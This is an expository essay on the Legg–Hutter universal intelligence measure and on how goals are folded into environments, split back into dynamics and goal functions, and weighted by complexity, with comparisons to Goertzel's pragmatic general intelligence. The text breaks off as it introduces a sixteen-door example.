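# Folding goals into environments in universal intelligence measures

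## What does the Legg–Hutter measure score, and where is the goal in it?

Universal intelligence, also called the Legg–Hutter score, is a mathematical measure of how well an agent achieves goals across many different situations. An agent is any system that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a robot, a dog or a person. *Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) sets out the measure in full. It gives each agent a single number by adding up the average reward the agent would collect in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate this number exactly. Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition to reason with and to build practical tests from, rather than as a test itself.

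Legg and Hutter began with experts' definitions of human intelligence, looked for what they had in common, and condensed the result into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Some of the definitions emphasize goals. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, for example, described intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants to attain, and noted that one person wants good grades while another wants to be a basketball player or a musician. D. K. Simonton put more weight on the environment, and spoke of the capacities that let someone adapt and thrive in any environment. The formula has a symbol for the agent and a symbol for the environment, but none for the goal, which is part of the environment. A small guessing game shows how the goal is built in.

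### The interaction loop

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent a perception, which consists of an observation (whatever the agent gets to see) and a reward (a number between 0 and 1). The agent then replies with an action from a finite list. The history is the record of the exchange so far, which Legg and Hutter write as o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on, with o for observations, r for rewards and a for actions.

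Formally, the agent is a rule, written π (pi), that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. For example, π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent takes action a₃ after seeing o₁ and r₁, doing a₁, and then seeing o₂ and r₂. The agent's inner workings do not matter, so it might be a program, a function that no computer could evaluate, or a human pushing buttons. The environment, written μ (mu), is a rule that takes the history and returns a probability for each possible next pair of observation and reward. It matters here that a single rule μ produces both the observation and the reward.

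The running example in *Universal Intelligence* is the Two Coins Game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, worth one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. Then the game repeats. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is 0 or 1. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 in every round.

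Reversing the payout, so that the player wins the dollar whenever her guess is wrong, changes neither how the coins fall nor what she sees. But guessing 1 still wins half the time, while guessing 0 or 2 now wins three quarters of the time. In the formalism this is a different environment, though most people would call it the same game with a new aim. Two environments differ whenever their rules μ assign different probabilities to the same events. After a guess of 0, for example, the pair "no heads, reward 1" has probability one quarter under the original rule and zero under the reversed rule, where "no heads, reward 0" has probability one quarter instead.

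Changing the coins also produces a new μ. Suppose the original payout rule applies again, but each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads now turn up 81 percent of the time, so the player should guess 2. This changes how the world behaves without changing her aim.

It helps to have names for the two ingredients. The dynamics are the part of an environment that produces observations in response to actions, with the rewards left out. A goal function is a rule that assigns a reward to each history of actions and observations. Combining dynamics and a goal function into one environment that pays out the rewards is called folding, after a verb that Legg and Hutter themselves use. The reversed payout keeps the dynamics and replaces the goal function; the biased coins do the opposite. (Whether every environment comes apart again into such a pair is a formal matter of its own.)

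### Value, complexity and the formula

Scoring an agent in one environment requires a single number for its success, and which of two agents scores higher can depend on how much later rewards count. In Legg and Hutter's example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900.

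The usual way to keep total reward finite is a discount factor, which multiplies a reward by a fixed fraction for each step into the future. Legg and Hutter rejected it as the final answer because each choice of factor would give a different measure. Instead, they require every environment to give a total reward of at most 1, however long the interaction lasts. The value of an agent in an environment, V(π, μ), is then the agent's expected total reward there.

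The Two Coins Game breaks this condition, since a lucky player could keep winning dollars forever. One repair is to pay half a dollar for a win in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The agent that always guesses 1 then has a value of 1/2 under either payout rule, and the agent that always guesses 0 has a value of 1/4 under the original rule and 3/4 under the reversed one. But half of all the money now depends on the first round, so the game favors impatient players. As Legg and Hutter put it, the rewards already have the temporal preference "factored in". That preference is arguably part of what somebody wants, and it too has moved into the environment.

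The set of environments, E, contains every environment of this bounded kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can include chance events, such as coin tosses, because only the probabilities must be computable, not the outcomes. Without this requirement, E would also include environments that have no finite description and that no computer could run as a test.

E is infinite, so the environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Many hypotheses fit what an agent has seen so far in an unfamiliar environment, and intelligent agents favour the simple ones. Under a good measure, doing so should raise their scores on average, which requires giving simple environments more weight.

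Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a universal computer chosen in advance, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string prints it. Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments and take the complexity of each environment's number. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one whose shortest description is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. The choice of reference machine affects these lengths and therefore the scores. No algorithm computes K for every string, so nobody can calculate the measure exactly.

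The formula puts the pieces together:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), with the sum running over every μ in E.

Read aloud, the formula is "The universal intelligence of agent pi is the sum, over every environment mu in the set E, of two to the power of minus K of mu, times the value of pi in mu." Υ is the Greek capital upsilon. Legg and Hutter match the formula to their informal sentence, with π as the agent, V as the ability to achieve, E as the wide range of environments and the weight as Occam's razor. They write that the goal is "implicit in the environment". Each term also has only one K, which measures a single program that generates both the observations and the rewards.

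Legg and Hutter (2006) took this merging further in an earlier technical report, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They observed that the whole sum equals the agent's value in a single environment that mixes all the others in proportion to their weights. The measure is then a single expected reward, to which every goal and every kind of dynamics contributes.

The measure gives narrow machines low scores, as Legg and Hutter intended. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very high value in the environment that represents chess and low values nearly everywhere else. Chess is a fairly complicated environment with a small weight, so Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter contrast it with Garry Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless "without significant human intervention". The rules of chess,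 however, define both the dynamics and the goal. Changing how knights move would alter the dynamics, while making the checkmated player the winner would alter only the goal. Kasparov could presumably cope with either change, so the contrast works without separating dynamics from goals, as does the formula.

The measure derives from the theory of AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI initially treats every computable environment as possible, with the same simplicity weights as prior probabilities. It revises those probabilities with each perception and always picks the action with the highest expected future reward. By construction, no agent has a higher Υ on the same reference machine. Like K, AIXI is incomputable, and its score is an upper bound that real systems can only approach.

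### Why the goal arrives as a reward

Legg and Hutter deliberately left out a goal symbol. Their 2007 paper starts from the requirement that an agent have an objective, since an intelligence without one would have no observable consequences. This raises the problem of how the agent finds out what its objective is.

One way to give an agent a goal is to build it in, as a chess program is built to deliver checkmate. But such an agent has only that one goal, and a measure of general ability should allow for agents that can take on many. Another way is to explain the goal in words. This works well for people, but most agents lack the necessary language, and explanation is not very effective even with a dog or a cat. This objection is somewhat weaker now that many AI systems take their tasks as written instructions. It still applies to a definition that should cover everything from a fly to a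 learning algorithm, as Legg and Hutter wanted.

Legg and Hutter's solution is a reward signal with the simplest meaning they could think of, namely how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. This goal is fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broad sense, because rewards can be given for anything. Similarly, a dog may only ever want treats, but a trainer who controls the treats can get it to roll over one day and fetch a ball the next. In this framework the environment determines when rewards arrive, so it also determines the goal in the broad sense. Legg and Hutter conclude that testing an agent in a particular way only requires specifying an environment.

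This argument for generality is hard to fault, because a reward channel demands almost nothing of the agent and can convey a very large range of aims. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback when they discuss intelligence tests for animals: "solving the task, and simply learning what the task is, become confounded". A dog that fails to fetch the ball may be unable to find it, or may not have grasped that fetching earns the treat. The Two Coins Game has the same ambiguity. A player who guesses 1 every round under the reversed payout may be wrong about the coins, or may understand them perfectly and have missed the change of rule. Her value is 1/2 in either case. Legg and Hutter advise care in interpreting such results, but they still adopt the reward channel because of their "need for generality".

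### The separate goal system

Legg and Hutter described an alternative in their reply to an objection about the cap on total reward. The designer of a board game can easily keep the total below 1, but it seems odd to impose such a limit when the environment is the whole universe.

Legg and Hutter answer that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. Strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans this interpretation happens inside the body, as when touching something hot causes pain. But if rewards were moved into the agent and it had full control of them, it could give itself the maximum reward forever, and the framework would become meaningless. They compare this to a person taking drugs.

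Legg and Hutter write that a "more accurate framework" would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. The cap on rewards would then be a property of the goal system rather than a constraint imposed on the universe. In their earlier technical report, from 2006, they called this three-part arrangement "the most accurate framework". In both texts, however, they set it aside, saying it is sufficient for their purposes to fold the goal mechanism into the environment and constrain the rewards the environment may give.

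That reason concerns only where to put the cap on rewards, and folding works equally well for that purpose. The objection they were answering was not about how easily an agent takes up a new goal, so the reason has no bearing on that question. Later theorists have gone back to the version with separate parts. For example, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to agents that maximise a utility function (a rule for ranking outcomes), and its environment produces only observations.

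Legg and Hutter's own summaries also tend to describe the environment and the goal separately, although the formula represents both with a single symbol, μ. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a survey from the same year, describes an agent that learns about the structure of the environment and about the goals it must accomplish to receive rewards. A few lines later, it gives the same formula as before.

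*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), the most recent restatement of the measure, lists environments and reward functions separately. This Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, whose team includes both Legg and Hutter, uses the score to give the idea of superintelligence some formal footing. It describes the score as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, which a footnote explains as "All computable environments with all computable reward functions." The glossary likewise describes AIXI as performing optimally on average over "environments and tasks". Elsewhere, the report defines an environment as a combination of dynamics and a reward function. But the footnote's "environments" must mean only the dynamics, because if they already included reward functions, the second half of the footnote would be redundant.

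The 2026 wording therefore makes explicit what the 2007 paper left implicit. It does not change the score, for which Genewein and colleagues refer readers to the original formalism. Their account of AIXI also shows what folding means for the agent. AIXI does not know the true dynamics or the true reward function, and each reward gives it only partial information about the task. It treats every computable combination of the two as a hypothesis and updates all the hypotheses together, so the same calculation handles uncertainty about how the world works and about what is rewarded.

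### Two kinds of breadth

When dynamics and goals are separated, "a wide range of environments" can mean two things. Goal breadth is the range of goals an agent achieves under fixed dynamics. Environment breadth is the range of dynamics in which an agent achieves a fixed goal. In the Two Coins Game, goal breadth means coping with both payout rules with the same coins, and environment breadth means coping with both kinds of coins under the same rule.

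Three simple agents show how the two can differ. A head-counter tallies past tosses and always guesses the most common result, whatever it gets paid. A payout-watcher assumes without checking that the coins are fair, but uses its rewards to learn whether correct or wrong guesses win. It guesses 1 if correct guesses win and picks 0 or 2 at random if wrong guesses win. A table learner, which follows a design by Legg and Hutter, keeps statistics on the rewards that followed each action, takes the best-paying action 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. The table gives the average dollars per round that each agent would earn in the original one-dollar game once it has finished learning.

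| Agent | Fair coins, correct guess wins | Fair coins, wrong guess wins | Biased coins, correct guess wins | Biased coins, wrong guess wins | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-counter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 2.00 |
| Payout-watcher | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 2.02 |
| Table learner | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 2.94 |

The head-counter and the payout-watcher end up with almost the same total, even though the head-counter adapts to new coins but not to a new rule, and the payout-watcher does the reverse. You couldn't tell them apart from their totals alone. This toy case has four equally weighted environments and no penalty for time spent learning, whereas Υ sums over far more environments, with very unequal weights.

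The table learner is the best argument for folding. It scores close to the maximum of 3.05, even though it only tracks which guesses are rewarded and doesn't represent coins and rules separately. An agent that learns from reward this way faces the same problem whether it gets new coins or a new rule.

Retargetability, which is easy to mistake for goal breadth, is how widely and easily someone can redirect a system to a new goal while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The head-counter has no goal breadth, since no amount of reward will change how it guesses. But a programmer could replace one instruction, "guess the most common result", with "guess the least common result" and leave the tally untouched. The edited program would do as well as possible under the reversed rule with either pair of coins. Υ does not measure how easy that edit is, because it scores a fixed rule for choosing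 actions, and the edited program is a different rule with its own score. Likewise, the universal intelligence of the unmodified Deep Blue would be the same whether the "human intervention" it would need took an afternoon or ten years.

When an agent has to work out its new goal from rewards, the score partly reflects the difficulty of doing so, because the agent loses reward in every round it spends finding out what is rewarded. The size of this loss depends on how the available reward is spread across rounds. If the available reward halves each round, an agent that needs ten rounds to learn the goal has missed its chance at 99.9 percent of the total. If the available rewards are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which also add up to 1, about 9 percent is still to come after ten rounds. The score does not separate reward lost by misunderstanding the goal from reward lost by misunderstanding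 the world in either case.

It is unclear how much this matters outside a toy example. An agent with a high Υ succeeds across an immense range of combined worlds and goals, and perhaps any agent that can do so is also easy to retarget to a new goal. Breadth over environments, in Legg and Hutter's sense of "environment", could then serve as a proxy for breadth over goals. But two agents with the same score may instead differ greatly in retargetability, if one succeeds mainly because it understands many worlds and the other because it can adopt many goals.

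## Can a goal be folded into an environment and taken out again?

Distinguishing goal breadth from environment breadth requires a way to separate goals from dynamics, but Legg and Hutter's environments combine the two. Combining dynamics and a goal function into such an environment is simple and leaves the agent's value unchanged. An environment can always be split into dynamics and a goal function, but often in more than one defensible way.

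### Folding

Let H be the record of observations, actions and rewards so far, and let h be the same record without the rewards. The dynamics ρ give the probability of each possible next observation, given h. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) uses "environment" to mean only these dynamics. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also models an environment as a program that takes actions and returns observations. He represents the agent's motive with a separate utility function, which assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. The goal function g plays a similar role here by setting the reward for each cycle.

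The folded environment runs through the same steps in every cycle. It draws an observation o from ρ, given h. It adds o to the record and applies g, which gives a reward r. Then it sends o and r to the agent together, and the agent replies with its next action. As a formula:

μ(o, r | H) = ρ(o | h) if r = g(h, o), and 0 for every other r.

This μ has the form that Legg and Hutter require of an environment, and it is computable if ρ and g are.

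In one version of the Two Coins Game, the coins are fair and the prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the player guesses 1 in the third round, the folded environment produces "one head, reward 1/8" with probability 1/2, and "no heads, reward 0" and "two heads, reward 0" with probability 1/4 each. Every other pair has probability zero. Using the reversed payout changes the rewards in these three pairs but not their probabilities.

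A folded pair must also respect the cap of 1 on total reward, and whether a goal does so can depend on the dynamics. A goal function that gives a reward of 1 whenever a bell rings stays within the cap if the bell can ring only once, but can exceed it if the bell can ring twice. So E, the set of environments that the measure sums over, does not contain every combination of dynamics and goal. A goal stays within the cap under any dynamics if no reward in round n exceeds 2^(−n). Legg and Hutter suggest geometric discounting as a simple way to impose the cap.

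Folding does not change how well the agent does. Compare the folded environment with the arrangement that Legg and Hutter called more accurate, in which a separate goal system reads the history and pays the agent. In both cases, the probability of a complete run is a product with two factors per cycle, namely ρ's probability for the observation and π's probability for the action. Any run in which a reward differs from the one g assigns has probability zero. The agent therefore receives the same signals with the same probabilities, responds in the same way, and expects the same total. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* keeps the two parts visible by writing value with one subscript for the environment and another for the utility function, and it recovers the usual reward total as a special case. Folding replaces the two subscripts with one and leaves the number as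 it was. (An agent that also receives a description of g has an extra input, so the comparison no longer applies to it directly.)

### How long is the description of a folded environment?

The weight of μ in the universal intelligence score depends on K(μ), so it matters how K(μ) relates to the complexities of ρ and g. Suppose the shortest program for ρ has 300 bits and the shortest program for g has 50. We get a program for μ by joining these two programs and adding a short fixed program in front that carries out the folding.

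This works because Legg and Hutter's reference machine is a prefix machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. The machine can therefore find the end of ρ's program without a separator. The fixed program in front has the same length for every pair, so

K(μ) ≤ K(ρ) + K(g) + c,

where c depends on the reference machine but not on ρ or g. In the example, K(μ) is at most 350 + c.

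A program for μ also contains enough information to rebuild each part. Adding up μ's probabilities over all rewards leaves the probabilities of the observations, which gives ρ. To rebuild g, work through a history from the first cycle and, at each observation, search for the reward to which μ gives a positive probability. Each of these procedures is a fixed program too, so neither K(ρ) nor K(g) can exceed K(μ) by more than a constant:

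K(μ) ≥ max(K(ρ), K(g)) − c′.

The lower bound holds only if K(g) is the length of the shortest program that gives the right rewards on histories that can occur under ρ. Suppose the guessing game uses two-headed coins, so every toss shows two heads. "Reward the guess if it matches the number of heads" and "reward the guess if it is 2" then always give the same rewards, so they fold into the same μ. Even a thousand-page schedule of prizes for tosses with no heads would not change μ, so nobody could recover it from μ.

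In the example, K(μ) lies between 300 and 350 bits, up to the constants. The bounds differ by about the smaller of the two complexities. When either part is simple, the environment is about as complex as the other part. Legg and Hutter describe such an environment. It is very complex, with rich relationships between actions and observations, but it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its goal function is trivial, so K(μ) is close to K(ρ) and the environment gets a tiny weight, even though an agent that does nothing is optimal. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence because they use Occam's razor to justify weighting environments by complexity, not difficulty.

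When both parts are complex, K(μ) depends on how much they have in common. Suppose a string of a million zeros and ones can't be printed by any program much shorter than itself. In round n, a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 if the nth digit is 1, and 0.1 if it is 0. The goal function rewards the player for naming the likelier side, however the coin lands. After a million rounds, the coin becomes fair and the rewards stop. Programs for ρ and g each need the string, so together they take about two million bits. A program for μ can store the string once and use it for both parts, so K(μ) is only about a million bits.

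If the goal now uses a second irregular string, unrelated to the coin, to decide which guess to reward, a program for μ must store both strings, and K(μ) rises to about two million bits. The extra million bits divide the weight by 2^1,000,000, although ρ and g separately are no more complex than before. K(ρ) + K(g) is therefore an upper bound on K(μ), up to the constant, but cannot replace it.

### Unfolding

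To take an environment apart, one can use the chain rule of probability. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses this rule to break the probability of a long interaction into one factor per cycle. The same rule breaks each cycle's factor in two:

μ(o, r | H) = μ(o | H) × μ(r | H, o).

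The first term on the right is the probability of the observation, and the second is the probability of the reward given that observation. In the third round of the Two Coins Game, after a guess of 1, the pair "one head, reward 1/8" has probability 1/2, which is the product of 1/2 for the single head and 1 for the reward that must follow it. For any environment that came from folding, the first term equals ρ, and the second is 1 for the reward g assigns and 0 for all others, so unfolding recovers ρ and g exactly on every history that can occur.

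E also contains environments that no such pair produces. In E, μ(o | H) can depend on past rewards, which ρ does not take as input, and μ(r | H, o) can give several rewards nonzero probability, while g returns only one.

Even where the method returns a proper pair, the result can look strange. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for no reward. From the top it slides back down whatever it does, and receives 16 times the reward for resting. Because the agent observes only its rewards, unfolding gives dynamics in which the observation never changes, and a goal function that uses the agent's past actions to compute whether it is at the top. Most people would say that the slide belongs to the world and only the rewards belong to the goal. If the environment also sent the observation "top" or "bottom", the dynamics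 would describe the slide and the goal function would be much simpler. The chain rule divides an environment by whether observations or rewards carry the information, which need not match anyone's idea of what is world and what is goal.

### Where the split is ambiguous

The simplest environments in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) are multi-armed bandits, which resemble a row of slot machines. Each lever has its own fixed odds, and there are no observations. Suppose the left lever pays out 60 percent of the time and the right lever 30 percent. No goal function can reproduce these random rewards, because the same record of actions can lead to a payout on one occasion and nothing on another.

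One remedy is to allow random goal functions, which makes the odds part of the goal. Another is to count the payout as something the agent observes. The odds then belong to the dynamics, and the goal function returns the reward in the latest observation. Hibbard represents reinforcement-learning agents this way. This second remedy works for every environment in E and gives them all the same goal, "collect what the reward signal shows". Under this representation, the environments differ only in their dynamics, so Υ contains only environment breadth.

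Replacing random rewards with their averages removes the randomness but changes the problem the agent faces. If the left lever always gives 0.6 and the right lever always gives 0.3, ignoring the cap on total reward, one pull of each is enough to identify the better lever. With random rewards of 1 or 0, one pull of each puts the better lever ahead 42 percent of the time, leaves a tie 46 percent of the time, and puts the worse lever ahead 12 percent of the time. An agent that learns from its rewards would therefore collect different amounts in the two versions.

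**Hidden state.** In another of the classes that Leike describes, the environment has an inner state that the agent cannot see. The state changes in response to the agent's actions, and both the observation and the reward depend on it. For example, one of the two coins could be hidden under a cup, with the usual payout rule. A player who guesses 1 and sees a head will then win if the hidden coin shows tails, which happens half the time. Alternatively, there could be no second coin, and the banker could decide at random, with even odds, whether to pay for a guess that the visible coin has not ruled out. The player's observations and rewards have the same probabilities in both cases, so the same μ fits a fixed goal in a partly hidden world and a random goal in a fully visible one equally well.

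Hibbard gives a way to turn a preference about hidden facts into a utility function on histories. He assigns a utility to each combination of history and hidden states, and then averages over the hidden states, using the probabilities from a model of the environment. The result depends on the model. If the coin under the cup is fair, a guess of 1 after a visible head is worth half the prize. If the hidden coin lands heads nine times in ten, the same guess is worth a tenth of the prize, although the player's aim, to match the number of heads, is the same in both cases. (Whether rewards can convey every aim about hidden facts is a larger question.)

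In the general setting, the next observation may depend on the whole history, including earlier rewards. Suppose the banker swaps in biased coins after the first payout. In the original game, payouts follow correct guesses and nothing else, so μ is the same whether the payout or the correct guess triggers the swap. The choice of trigger matters when somebody reverses the payout, so that wrong guesses are paid, and tries to leave the dynamics alone. The biased coins then arrive after the first wrong guess if payouts trigger the swap, but still arrive after the first correct guess if correct guesses trigger it.

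The formal split gives only one of these answers. Since ρ takes no rewards as input, unfolding returns the version in which correct guesses trigger the swap, even if the banker's actual rule depends on payouts. If the payouts are also random, there may be no suitable ρ, because the coins then depend on a payment that the record h omits.

This ambiguity is the most serious one for measuring goal breadth, which requires changing the goal while the dynamics stay fixed. A single environment does not always determine what the same dynamics with another goal would be. The solution is to choose the dynamics and goals before folding them together. Hibbard and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* start from separate parts, and a test builder can do the same by listing dynamics and goal functions separately, then combining them. The tester then knows which pair each environment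 came from, even if other pairs would have produced the same one.

### An illustration with sixteen environments

Suppose a tester has four dynamics, D1 to D4, and four goals, G1 to G4. The shortest description of Di takes i bits, and the shortest description of Gj takes j bits. Assume that all sixteen combinations respect the cap on reward, and that describing Di together with Gj takes exactly i + j bits, so the pair has weight 2^(−(i+j)). Real descriptions are far longer, and the complexity of a real pair need not equal the sum of the complexities of its dynamics and its goal.

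| Weight of each pair | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.469 |
| D2 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.234 |
| D3 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.117 |
| D4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.059 |
| Total | 0.469 | 0.234 | 0.117 | 0.059 | 0.879 |

An agent scores 1 for each pair in which it succeeds and 0 for each pair in which it fails, and its total is the sum of the weighted scores. An agent that succeeds everywhere gets 0.879. An agent that achieves all four goals in D1, and nothing in any other world, has as much goal breadth as the grid allows and no environment breadth. An agent that achieves only G1, but in all four worlds, has the reverse. Both get 0.469. An agent that succeeds only on the diagonal, with G1 in D1, G2 in D2 and so on, gets 0.332, even though it achieves every goal somewhere and achieves something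 in every world.

The tie at 0.469 is not a rare accident. There are 65,536 possible patterns of success and failure on this grid, and 512 of them give exactly that score. (Some patterns may be out of reach for any single agent. If two environments start identically but reward opposite first moves, nobody can do perfectly in both.)

Folding preserves the value of each pair, so a list of all sixteen values would still show whether an agent's successes run along a row, down a column or along the diagonal. Υ is only the sum of these values, so it loses that pattern. Publishing the sixteen values next to the total would keep it, at least in a test whose author chose the dynamics and goals separately.

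In this grid, adding one bit to the description of a goal lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the description of the dynamics. An agent that loses G4 in D1 but gains G1 in D4 therefore keeps the same score, since each pair has a weight of 0.031. The weights also heavily favour the simplest pairs. An agent that succeeds only at G1 in D1 scores 0.250, while an agent that succeeds at G2, G3 and G4 in each of D2, D3 and D4 scores 0.191.

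The rate depends on the description lengths. If the four goals took 1, 3, 5 and 7 bits and the dynamics stayed as they are, the agent with all four goals in D1 would drop to 0.332 and the agent with G1 in all four worlds would remain at 0.469, even though neither agent had changed. The tie in the original grid depends on the assumption that goals and dynamics get longer at the same pace.

### Resources and starting positions

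Success at many goals in one world may have little to do with intelligence, even though reading along a row of the grid seems a natural way to measure goal breadth. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with an objection to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. A gift of a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making the person any smarter in the usual sense. The same is true of physical strength, good looks and influential friends.

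*Summary of the sequence*, another forum post, bases a formal definition of power on the same observation. An agent has power in a given state if, starting there, it can earn high reward under many different reward functions. For example, money and social connections are useful whether somebody wants to become a janitor or the President of the United States. Under this definition, the ability to achieve many different goals can be a property of the agent's starting state.

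A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied that the billion-dollar objection confuses achieving many goals in one fixed environment, which reflects power or resources, with earning high reward in many environments, which the Legg–Hutter score measures. In the formalism, having a billion dollars is a fact about the environment, and the only thing an agent keeps from one environment to the next is its way of choosing actions.

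The reply also shows how to use goal breadth without rewarding wealth. Every agent enters a given environment at the same point, before anything has happened. If D1 starts each agent off with a billion dollars, any difference between the agents' top rows in the grid must come from how they act. A single agent's row shows little on its own. Legg and Hutter point out that some environments give high reward even to an agent that acts at random. In an easy enough environment, such an agent might achieve all four goals, so a tester should compare rows between agents, with a random agent as the baseline.

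The original poster was only partly satisfied, because a billion dollars would help almost anyone, in any country and any job, from 1900 to 2020, which is already a wide range of environments. Knowing the birth and death dates of American presidents normally counts toward intelligence, though it helps with far less. Charisma and strength also seem to belong to the person, not the surroundings. The commenter replied that the score applies to learning algorithms. An algorithm can have built-in social skills, which rightly count, but not physical strength, which has to be part of the environment's state. The poster accepted that the formal definition works under these modelling assumptions, but still thought the one-sentence version misleads without them. The commenter conceded that the boundary between agent and environment blurs once the agent is physically part of its world.

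Computing power falls on the agent's side of that boundary. Legg and Hutter decline to judge intelligence relative to the resources an agent uses. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. An equal start therefore removes differences in money but not in hardware. If one of two agents achieves more goals in D1 only because it runs on a faster computer and can search further ahead before each move, the measure still counts the difference as intelligence.

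## What changes when the agent is told its goal?

An agent in the Legg–Hutter framework has to work out its goal from its rewards. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Ben Goertzel (2010) proposed a measure called pragmatic general intelligence, in which the agent receives each goal as an input. The measure has one set of weights for environments and another for goals. Goertzel meant it to fit people and practical AI systems, which are universal to some extent but also specialised to particular environments and goals.

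### Goertzel's formula

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, sets the definition out again. A goal is now a separate object, a function that takes a stretch of history and returns rewards. In each cycle the agent receives an observation, a reward and the current goal, and that goal determines the reward. The score is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(|T|) V(π, μ, g, T),

with the sum running over all environments μ, goals g and time intervals T. Π is the Greek capital pi. The weight ν(μ) (nu) says how much an environment counts, and γ(g, μ) (gamma) says how much a goal counts within that environment. Catching fish can therefore have a large weight at sea and none in a desert. The term τ (tau) is 1 if it makes sense to judge this goal in this environment over an interval of this length, and 0 if it does not. Two moves are too few to judge a game of chess, for instance.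 V is the total reward the agent can expect during the interval T while it is pursuing g.

| | Υ (Legg and Hutter) | Π (Goertzel) |
|---|---|---|
| The sum runs over | environments, rewards included | environments, goals and time intervals |
| Weight | 2^(−K(μ)), one weight for dynamics and goal together | ν(μ) for the environment times γ(g, μ) for the goal |
| Value | expected reward over the whole interaction, at most 1 | expected reward during an interval that suits the goal |
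| The agent receives | observations and rewards | observations, rewards and goals |

Goertzel still uses μ for the environment, but the rewards now come from g, so μ determines only the observations and serves as the dynamics.

Choosing a reference machine fixes every weight in Υ, but ν and γ remain open. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe (2017) explain that the change was meant to treat the complexity of goals and the complexity of environments "in a more balanced way". They admit one weakness: the result always depends on who defines the complexity measure. But they also point out that people are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen, and a tester can set ν to reflect the kind of world people live in. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) makes the same point without formulas: limited resources bias every real intelligence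 toward certain sorts of goals and environments.

The time term, τ, partly replaces Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward. Their cap requires the environment to build in a preference between early and late rewards, while τ allows a different time scale for each goal. But τ depends only on an interval's length, and an endless interaction contains infinitely many ten-step intervals. If the agent's expected reward in each of them is at least some fixed positive amount, the sum is infinite. Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where the sum converges, so a tester would have to pick particular intervals or weight them separately. Long goals also have an advantage, because with rewards of up to 1 per step, a goal judged over a hundred steps can add a hundred times as much as a goal judged over one step, unless γ offsets the difference.

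Weighting goals separately and showing the agent its goal are independent changes, since a tester could do the first and still keep the goal secret. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) relates Goertzel's measure to scoring agents on a restricted set of environments, which involves only the weights. Telling the agent its goal changes what it can do. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) writes a goal-conditioned policy as π(a | h; ψ), the probability of action a given the history h and the goal ψ (psi). *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defines a goal-conditional agent as one whose input includes a task. Such an agent is in effect a family of policies, one for each goal. An agent that isn't told its goal has only one policy, and its behaviour can't depend on the goal until the rewards or something else it observes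 reveal it.

The two measures look almost identical when stated informally. Goertzel describes intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. According to *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), this agrees with Legg and Hutter's informal definition "from a foundational point of view". The measures can still give very different scores, as an invented game with sixteen doors shows.

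### Sixteen doors

An agent faces sixteen numbered doors and opens one in each attempt. Every door leads to the same empty room. One door is the goal, and opening it earns a point. Because the rooms look alike, the dynamics are the same for all sixteen possible goals, and only the rewards differ.

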